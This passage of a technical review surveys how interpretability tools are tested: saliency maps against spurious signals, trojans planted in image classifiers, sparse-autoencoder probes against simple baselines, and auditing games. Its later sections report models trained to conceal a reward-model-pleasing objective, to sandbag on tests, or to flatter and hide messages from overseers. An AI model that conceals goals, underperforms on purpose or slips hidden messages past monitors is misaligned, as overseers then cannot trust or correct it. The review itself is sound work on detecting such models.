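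People firmly rejected the models with the other bugs, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The photographs for the spurious model had the same backgrounds as its training images, so its predictions showed little sign of the bug and people had to detect it from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on maps in a task where they can't judge the predictions. Every participant saw maps, so the study couldn't measure how much the maps helped.

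### Known and unknown signals

A follow-up study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included a comparison group without explanations and varied what people knew. It gives the example of an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

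The team trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class. To confirm that a model had learned this signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that carried the signal in training. They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

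Let $E_s$ and $E_n$ be the maps from a spurious and a normal model, $x^+$ an image with the signal, $x$ an image without it, and $m$ a mask showing where the signal is. Three of the study's measures, all based on SSIM, are:

- Known-signal detection, $\text{sim}(E_s(x^+), m)$: does the map mark the signal when the model uses it?
- False alarm, $\text{sim}(E_n(x^+), m)$: does the map mark the signal even when the model ignores it?
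- Cause for concern, $\text{sim}(E_s(x), E_n(x))$: do the two models' maps look alike on ordinary images? If so, an auditor who has only ordinary images gets no warning.

These are the first two measures for the hospital tag:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
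| Dogs, model uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps from all four methods mark the tag when the model uses it, but they also mark it when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient marks the tag slightly more when the model ignores it. A marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, even for an auditor who already suspected the tag. For the blurred background, the detection score was at most 0.35, so the maps missed that signal even when the researchers knew where to look.

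The cause-for-concern scores for the tag are harder to interpret. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, meaning its maps looked much the same for both models. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so their maps did change. However, gradients are noisy, so the maps of two sound models might differ just as much. An auditor also has no normal copy of the model to compare with, and a map that looks different doesn't point to a hospital tag.

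The stronger evidence is a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The team warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the model's predictions. In TCAV, a user collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method estimates how sensitive a class is to that concept. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The medians were:

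| | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who were not warned gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, which is neutral, when they saw any of the explanations, and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations had some effect, but a neutral rating would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the model. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected it. The warning did not change the median rating among SmoothGrad users.

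TCAV did well here because someone had thought to test for the spurious signal. When the team looked only at scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, they couldn't distinguish the spurious model from a normal one. Saliency maps and lists of influential images depend on a similar choice, because the auditor has to examine an image that contains the tag to learn about it. If one image in 100 has the tag, an auditor who looks at 50 random maps has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and must then realise that it matters.

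### Finding trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, looked for faults that an ordinary test set would not reveal. They planted 12 trojans in a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. There were four of each of these types:

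- Patch: a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Style: repainting a picture in the style of a jaguar's coat makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- Natural feature: a photograph that happens to include a fork becomes a "cicada".

To plant the bugs, the team altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural feature. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the natural features worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

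Casper and colleagues gave saliency maps an advantage by testing them on images that already contained a patch. They scored each map by its correlation with the patch's true location and used an edge detector as the baseline. Of 16 attribution methods, only six beat the baseline on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes, so it measures a patch's effect directly. They caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, large features, and combinations of features.

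The main experiment used feature synthesis, which creates images that push the network towards a chosen answer. This lets a user search for a trigger without a picture that contains it. One approach, feature visualisation, adjusts an image until a particular neuron responds strongly. Another trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier. A new method, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that activate the network in a similar way to these patches, because people find natural images easier to describe.

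The team tested nine synthesis methods on 1,000 people. A separate group of 100 saw the images from each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. Participants looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Participants using the best method were right 49% of the time. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. No method helped much with the style trojans. Participants who saw images from all nine methods did slightly better than those using the best single method, but the difference could have been chance. Visualising the neuron for the wrong answer worked better than visualising neurons deeper inside the network, which often responded to irrelevant things.

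A low score here doesn't prove that a method is useless, since the test used only 12 trojans and one style of question. But the test was easy in some ways. Casper and colleagues point out that planted trojans tend to create stronger associations than natural faults do. The options included the right answer, and the researchers had already aimed each method at the class that the trojan produced.

The same benchmark led to a competition with further tests on people. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the best of four featured entries, an improved version of the image generator, beat the 49% record. Across the two rounds, at least one method worked for every patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained unsolved.

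In a harder part of the competition, entrants had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. They knew the triggers were everyday objects and knew which wrong answer each one produced. Of five entries, two identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One, TextCAVs, started with a long list of words and estimated how sensitive each class was to each word in both networks. Words that mattered much more in the trojaned network were likely triggers. The other, the improved generator, looked for classes that only the trojaned network confused. An auditor can use this approach if a fault entered during later training and an earlier version of the model survives, but not if the fault was there from the start, because then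 there is no clean version to compare with.

### A score that agreed with a debugging test

Some evidence suggests that an automatic score can identify the more useful map. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three "trend tests", which check whether a map changes in step with the model. In one, the researcher trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appears in the image, and saves copies of the network during training. For each copy, they record the probability $p_i$ of the chosen answer and the share $s_i$ of the square that lies among the map's top 10% of pixels. The score is the correlation between $p_i$ and $s_i$ across the copies, so a method does well if its map moves onto the square as the network learns to use it. Another test keeps the network fixed and reveals the square gradually. The third uses no square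 and compares changes in the map with changes in the network's training loss.

To see whether trend tests help with debugging, He and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes against coasts and cats in bedrooms. The network classified 90% of images correctly from backgrounds alone and 58% from objects alone. The trend tests ranked Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, a combination of two gradient methods, above plain Integrated Gradients. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared also matched a mask of the background better, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.25.

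This result is encouraging but limited. With only two methods to rank, the rankings would have agreed half the time by chance. The experiment used one network and a fault the researchers already knew about, and no users took part. The mask may also have been unfair to Integrated Gradients, which marked both the aeroplane and the sky. When the team put cats on coasts and aeroplanes in bedrooms, the network followed the background in only 65% of cases, so it was using the objects too.

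The trojan results also conflict with the trend tests on Integrated Gradients. The trend tests placed it among the most faithful methods, but in the trojan experiment it did no better on average than an edge detector at locating a patch. Occlusion scored well on images in both. The networks and images were different, so neither result refutes the other, but a good trend score doesn't guarantee that a map will help locate a planted fault.

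### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate confirmation from discovery. In confirmation, the auditor already suspects a particular signal, such as a hospital tag, and checks whether the model uses it, while in discovery the auditor must first work out what to suspect. The explanations did best at confirmation, at least for signals people can see. In their review of earlier work, Adebayo and colleagues trace much of the apparent conflict in the literature to this difference. Many successful demonstrations of explanation methods involved a signal the researchers already knew or suspected.

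Auditors need an explanation least when they are confirming a suspicion, because they can change the suspected feature and run the model again, as with the postcode in the refused loan. The 2022 study used this procedure to decide which of its models were spurious. An explanation may still help when the suspected feature, such as a patient's posture, is hard to add or remove.

The trojan benchmark is closer to discovery, but it leaves out much of the search. An auditor who didn't know which classes were suspect would have to apply the best method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At ten images per class, the auditor would have 10,000 images to look through, and only 16 of the classes would have a trojan, including the four secret ones. Most of the images would show harmless things that the network had learned properly, along with some meaningless oddities that look suspicious. The 49% success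 rate doesn't measure how often people would raise a false alarm on a class with no trojan, because every question had a real trigger among its options.

Generating suspicions automatically is one way to make discovery easier. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It separated the hospital tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur, and a concept missing from the candidates can't be tested.

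*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gives the job to an AI agent with no fixed list of candidate features. The agent is told which object a model recognises, say a teddy bear, and has to find out what else affects the model's score. It can generate pictures, edit them and see how the score changes. When it concludes, for example, that the model gives teddy bears higher scores in classrooms, the system creates new pictures with and without that feature. If the scores don't differ enough, the agent revises its idea, perhaps to teddy bears with children, and tries again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

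The team tested the agent on 130 simulated models covering 18 kinds of fault, and it did better with these rounds of revision than without them. The planted faults were simpler than learned ones, because each model combined an ordinary object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when a certain feature was missing. The agent also reported faults that nobody had planted. It found that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a version of the YOLOv8 detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It found these faults using only the models' inputs and outputs.

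## Comparing the method with cheaper alternatives

Instead of interpretability tools, researchers can use black-box methods like the picture-editing agent, or easier alternatives such as fitting a simple classifier, writing an instruction into the prompt, or asking the model to explain itself. Comparing an SAE with the partly random ones built by Korznikov and colleagues shows whether training improves its scores. To find out whether the SAE is worth using, researchers have to compare it with these alternatives. Several teams did this in 2025, and many researchers became much less optimistic about SAEs as a result.

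### What makes a comparison fair

A fair baseline has the same data and information as the method it is compared with, and the researcher puts equal effort into building and tuning both. Equal effort is easy to neglect because researchers usually want their own method to win.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, nearly made this mistake. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes on activations. Kantamneni's team found the opposite. When both kinds of probe saw only the last token of each text, the SAE probe won on just 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's SAE probe had used the highest value of each latent anywhere in the text, so the team tried that too, and the win rate rose to 19.6%. But their ordinary probe still saw only the last token. (Anthropic's baseline had used the whole text, but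 by taking the highest value of each activation dimension, which works poorly.) The team therefore built an ordinary probe that computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ determines what the probe looks for there. With this baseline included, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team described this as a pattern: promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

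Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 50 SAE probes, each with a true score of 0.80, and the test set adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 50 will score about 0.845 by luck, and will seem to beat a baseline tested once. The researcher can avoid this by choosing settings on separate validation data and using the test set only for the final score.

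The comparison should also match the user's situation. An auditor who has no examples of a model's deception, and can't produce any, can't train a probe to detect it, so a probe's better score on labelled data is of little help to them.

### Probes on SAE latents

SAE latents are computed from activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They can only help by making the existing information easier to learn from. This should matter most when training examples are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differ from the training texts, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested all four conditions.

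The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers fitted to the raw activations, with ten settings each. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

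The main test imitates someone choosing from a toolkit:

1. Train all the baselines and pick the one with the best validation AUC.
2. Record its AUC on the test set.
3. Repeat both steps with the SAE probes added to the candidates.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Some SAE probes that did better on the validation data did worse on new texts. The team then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive ones from 5% to 95%. SAE probes made no meaningful difference at any of these settings.

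Mislabelled data also corrupt the validation scores, so for that condition the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe. They did the same for eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, and the SAE probe often did worse. In one of these tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. This failure can't be predicted from the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms". An auditor who relied on a latent labelled "deception" could miss deception in another language for the same reason.

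Among eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, later ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, a task with a direct use in safety. They added jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. They also turned some alarming text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used other collections of prompts, two unfamiliar jailbreaks, and different harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

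A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and 0.999 on new kinds. Single SAE latents couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They suspected that the SAEs might lack the right concepts because they hadn't been trained on real chats, but further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

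The SAEs were also losing relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompt types and by 0.048 on new ones. On new prompts, the probe would misrank about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The reconstructions kept nearly everything that mattered for familiar prompts, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

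The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, which the team noticed because one of the most useful SAE latents responded to question marks. They fixed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a cleanup that SAEs had made possible.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and negative findings by others, but did not conclude that SAEs were useless. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, objected in a comment that the experiment doesn't test how well an SAE separates a model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, since harmful intent may not depend on just a few concepts. A member of the team replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for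 tasks people care about, and that a gap this large suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks may be right about what the result means for SAEs in general, but the linear probe is the better choice for an auditor who needs to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples.

### Detecting and steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and on steering a model to include that concept in its answers. The team drew 500 concepts from published SAE labels for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma models). For each concept, they generated 144 labelled training examples for less than a cent. Taking the concepts from SAE labels should have favoured SAEs, because every concept came with a latent that was supposed to match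 it.

For steering, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model babble about bridges. These are averages over the four settings:

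| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by published label | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
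| Word counts | yes | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. The difference in means is the simple steering vector described earlier.

Much of the SAE's disadvantage in detection came from unequal data. Using the labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. The vocabulary of these artificial texts was usually enough to identify the concept, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model.

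Choosing a latent with the examples did not improve steering, which fits Chanin's finding that detection scores don't depend on a latent's direction. Similarly, the linear probe had one of the best scores for detection and one of the worst for steering.

In AxBench, prompting beat the other methods at steering by a wide margin. Someone who just wants an answer about bridges won't mind that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. But auditors often steer for a different reason, such as to make a model confess to something. A model with a hidden goal might ignore an instruction to be honest, and AxBench doesn't test that case.

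### Better-chosen latents

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the SAEs' weak results. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that SAEs steer well if one selects the right latents, and they proposed an output score to help identify them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested both ideas in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag if it was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. After removing latents with low output scores, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

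With labels from several of the forums, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts, and the new topics were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. SAEs still scored lower than prompting overall, though they nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept.

These results support the claim that SAEs steer better when users choose latents well. The chosen latents beat random ones even under their old published labels, so the improvement didn't come only from better labels. Removing the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly. These results don't give developers who can prompt the model a reason to use an SAE, and Jørgensen and Hansen agree that steering with latents damages the model and is less suitable for production. They consider it valuable in research for confirming that a latent has the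 effect its label describes.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks where the user already knows the concept. Training a probe for harmful intent or prompting a model to mention a bridge requires someone to name the concept first. An SAE produces a list of thousands of concepts that nobody named in advance. A researcher studying which headlines attract clicks could search that list and find, for example, that surprise predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues argue that the usual baselines are much worse at this kind of search. An auditor looking for an unknown fault can't name the concept in advance either, so this is the most relevant defence of SAEs for audits.

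Researchers using SAEs have found things they weren't looking for, such as the question marks in the DeepMind data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

However, the team could have found this without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its output, too, was highest on punctuation. On a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both the probe and a single latent revealed labelling mistakes. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent was much more accurate than the probe, presumably because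 only the probe had learned from the wrong labels. An SAE also splits a difference into many separately labelled parts, while a probe gives only one direction to interpret.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested discovery more directly. Model diffing means finding differences in behaviour between two models, such as the versions before and after an update. The team gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and compared two ways of analysing the replies. In the plain approach, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, then the system groups similar differences and summarises each group. In the SAE approach, a separate "reader" model processes the replies, and the system looks for latents that are active more often on one model's replies. A judge model then checked the findings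 on 500 new prompts.

The first pair was a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Both approaches found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. This finding applied to only about 17 of the new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model on each of them. Only the plain approach detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

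The second pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both approaches found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The SAE approach described this as more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table in plain text, while the plain approach described it as using tables to organise information. Across all the experiments, the two approaches were about equally accurate and their findings about equally interesting, but the plain one described behaviour at a more useful level.

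In the third pair, a fine-tuned Gemma model had an unstated assumption that its user was a woman. Neither approach found this, because the assumption never showed up in the replies to these prompts. An SAE on the Gemma model might have found it, but the SAE here was attached to the reader model and wasn't applied to Gemma's activations. The experiment therefore shows that a plain language model is about as good as an SAE at discovering differences in text. It doesn't show whether an SAE can discover something that a model computes but doesn't express, and discovering such things is the main reason an auditor would want an SAE.

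In defending interpretability, Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unforeseen problems, and more to cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might learn to tell people what they believe is correct or what it believes is correct, and the two are hard to tell apart using examples on which both give the same answer. Marks and colleagues had used SAEs in a simpler case of this kind. A classifier predicted people's professions partly from their gender, and they removed the latents related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still thinks the argument holds for harder cases. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as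 much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### Asking the model

The easiest baseline is to ask the model why it behaves as it does. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate what the model's answers reveal from what a white-box tool adds.

The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each according to its own randomly generated hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, including brand, price and horsepower. Its rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of the fields, for example "yes if the car is new and costs less than $40,000". The other scenarios concern choosing films and judging whether a request breaks a safety policy. A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to state the true reason, and the rest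 to give a false reason based on fields their rule ignores.

The test has four steps:

1. An agent sees ten random inputs with the model's decisions.
2. It may also receive one tool's output for those ten inputs, or the model's own explanations. To get these, the researchers start the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", and let it continue.
3. GPT-5.1 writes down what it thinks the rule is.
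4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is how often it matches the model's decisions.

All the agents get the same ten examples and the same instructions, so they differ only in the extra information they receive. In AuditBench, by contrast, investigators can question the model as often as they like.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's decision on it and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

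$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, measured in nats. A fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. The proof takes a few steps:

- If the predictor believes that "yes" has probability $p$, its best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$.
- If the tool's output changes $p$ to $q$, accuracy can improve on average by at most the average of $|q-p|$.
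- Pinsker's inequality limits $|q - p|$ to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new belief is from the old one.
- The average of $K$ is the information $I$, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats. A predictor that starts at 50% and moves to 55% or 45% with equal probability gains 5 points from almost exactly this much information. If it instead starts at 75% and moves to 80% or 70% with equal probability, it receives nearly 0.007 nats, but its accuracy doesn't change because it guesses "yes" either way. And if the model's own explanation of its rule is already complete and accurate, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve on the best use of that explanation.

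These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Extra information | No explanation learned | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ten examples only) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

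RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified backward pass to calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. Circuit tracing is meant to follow the computation through the model step by step.

Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any tool when its explanations were true, and slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were false. False explanations perhaps did little harm because GPT-5.1 could check them against the ten decisions. An auditor who doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are honest can make the same check.

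The two gradient methods gained about 3 to 5 points over the examples alone when the model had learned no explanation or a false one. The logit lens and the SAE stayed within a point of that baseline in all three conditions, while circuit tracing ranged from half a point above it to 2.3 points below. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, but the gradient methods were ahead in every condition. All the agents also saw the same examples, so the comparisons probably have less error than those margins.

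The gradient methods helped more with identifying which fields mattered than with finding exact thresholds. Among models without explanations, the agent scored 78.4 with RelP and 61.6 with examples alone on a measure of whether it had named the right fields. RelP's advantage in accuracy was also larger when there were fewer examples, at about 10 points with only three.

To explain why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues used several tools' outputs to score each field's importance and measured what the scores depended on. They used the 80 car-buying models that had learned no explanation, and the five fields with two possible values, such as new or used.

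| Share of variation explained by | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some fields higher scores than others in nearly every model, whatever the rule. From these scores, an agent can learn what the text is about, but not how the model decides. A gradient measures sensitivity to the input, so it is large for fields that affect the decision. The SAE scores in the table depend on none of the three. Other ways of ranking latents gave scores that depended more on the field's identity, but hardly more on the rule. The reason for circuit tracing's poor results is less clear because the analysis doesn't include it.

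The 2018 randomisation tests raised doubts about the family of methods that includes gradients. The plain gradient passed those tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, failed. RelP also alters the backward pass, so the plain gradient's success doesn't show that RelP would pass. But every Pando model has its own random rule, and RelP's scores could not have followed those rules unless they depended on what each model had learned.

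In AxBench, gradient-based methods also came last at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Integrated Gradients had an AUC of 0.426 and gradient times input 0.246, both worse than guessing. In Pando, the task was to find which parts of an input affected a decision, which is much closer to what gradients measure.

The gains from gradients look smaller beside another baseline in the same study. A program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions. Without looking inside the model, it beat the plain gradient in two conditions and came within 0.2 points of RelP in the third. The program had an unfair advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree, and GPT-5.1 didn't have that information. Still, its scores show that GPT-5.1 wasn't getting everything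 it could from the ten examples, so part of a tool's gain may come from helping the agent use information it already had.

Pando is also an easy case in some respects because it uses a small model, short rules and clearly named fields, although its narrow training may have damaged the models in ways that affect the tools. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. The agent ran 78 experiments, including some with SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, but found no new kind of useful signal. Its best version combined RelP with better prompts and automatically generated candidate rules, and was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP alone.

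## Giving the tool to an investigator and measuring uplift

The agents in Pando worked from ten ready-made examples, but auditors have to choose what to ask the model, notice when something is odd, and keep testing until they can state what is wrong. An auditing game covers all of this, because investigators must find a planted fault with whatever access the rules allow. A tool gets credit only if it leads them to the right conclusion, which is much closer to what an auditor needs than a reconstruction or label score.

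### A game with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. It was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew that users would not like the result. (A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use it to score another model's answers during training.)

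According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new papers, reports that the model also acted on the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.

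Four teams then investigated the model. An anonymous set of notes, *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, lists what each team could use:

| Team | Weights and training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

The two teams with SAEs quickly found latents related to reward-model bias, so SAEs can lead people to a hidden objective. We can't tell from the game how much SAEs added, because Team 3 succeeded without them. Team 4 lacked the weights and the training data as well as SAEs, so its failure doesn't isolate the effect of SAEs. There were also only four teams. If one was going to fail whatever tools it had, there was a 50% chance that it would be one of the two without SAEs. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

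AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the project's agents could solve the reward-model game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents, which an auditor with access to that data could do directly.

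Human teams can also fail at auditing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for models that hid their abilities during tests. It classified only one of five models correctly using prompts and probes, and two of five once it could also train the models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box ways of extracting a model's secret, but in fixed tests without an investigator.

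### How AuditBench works

AuditBench makes the game repeatable on a larger scale. Its 56 target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

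Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

- Transcripts: the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Synthetic documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

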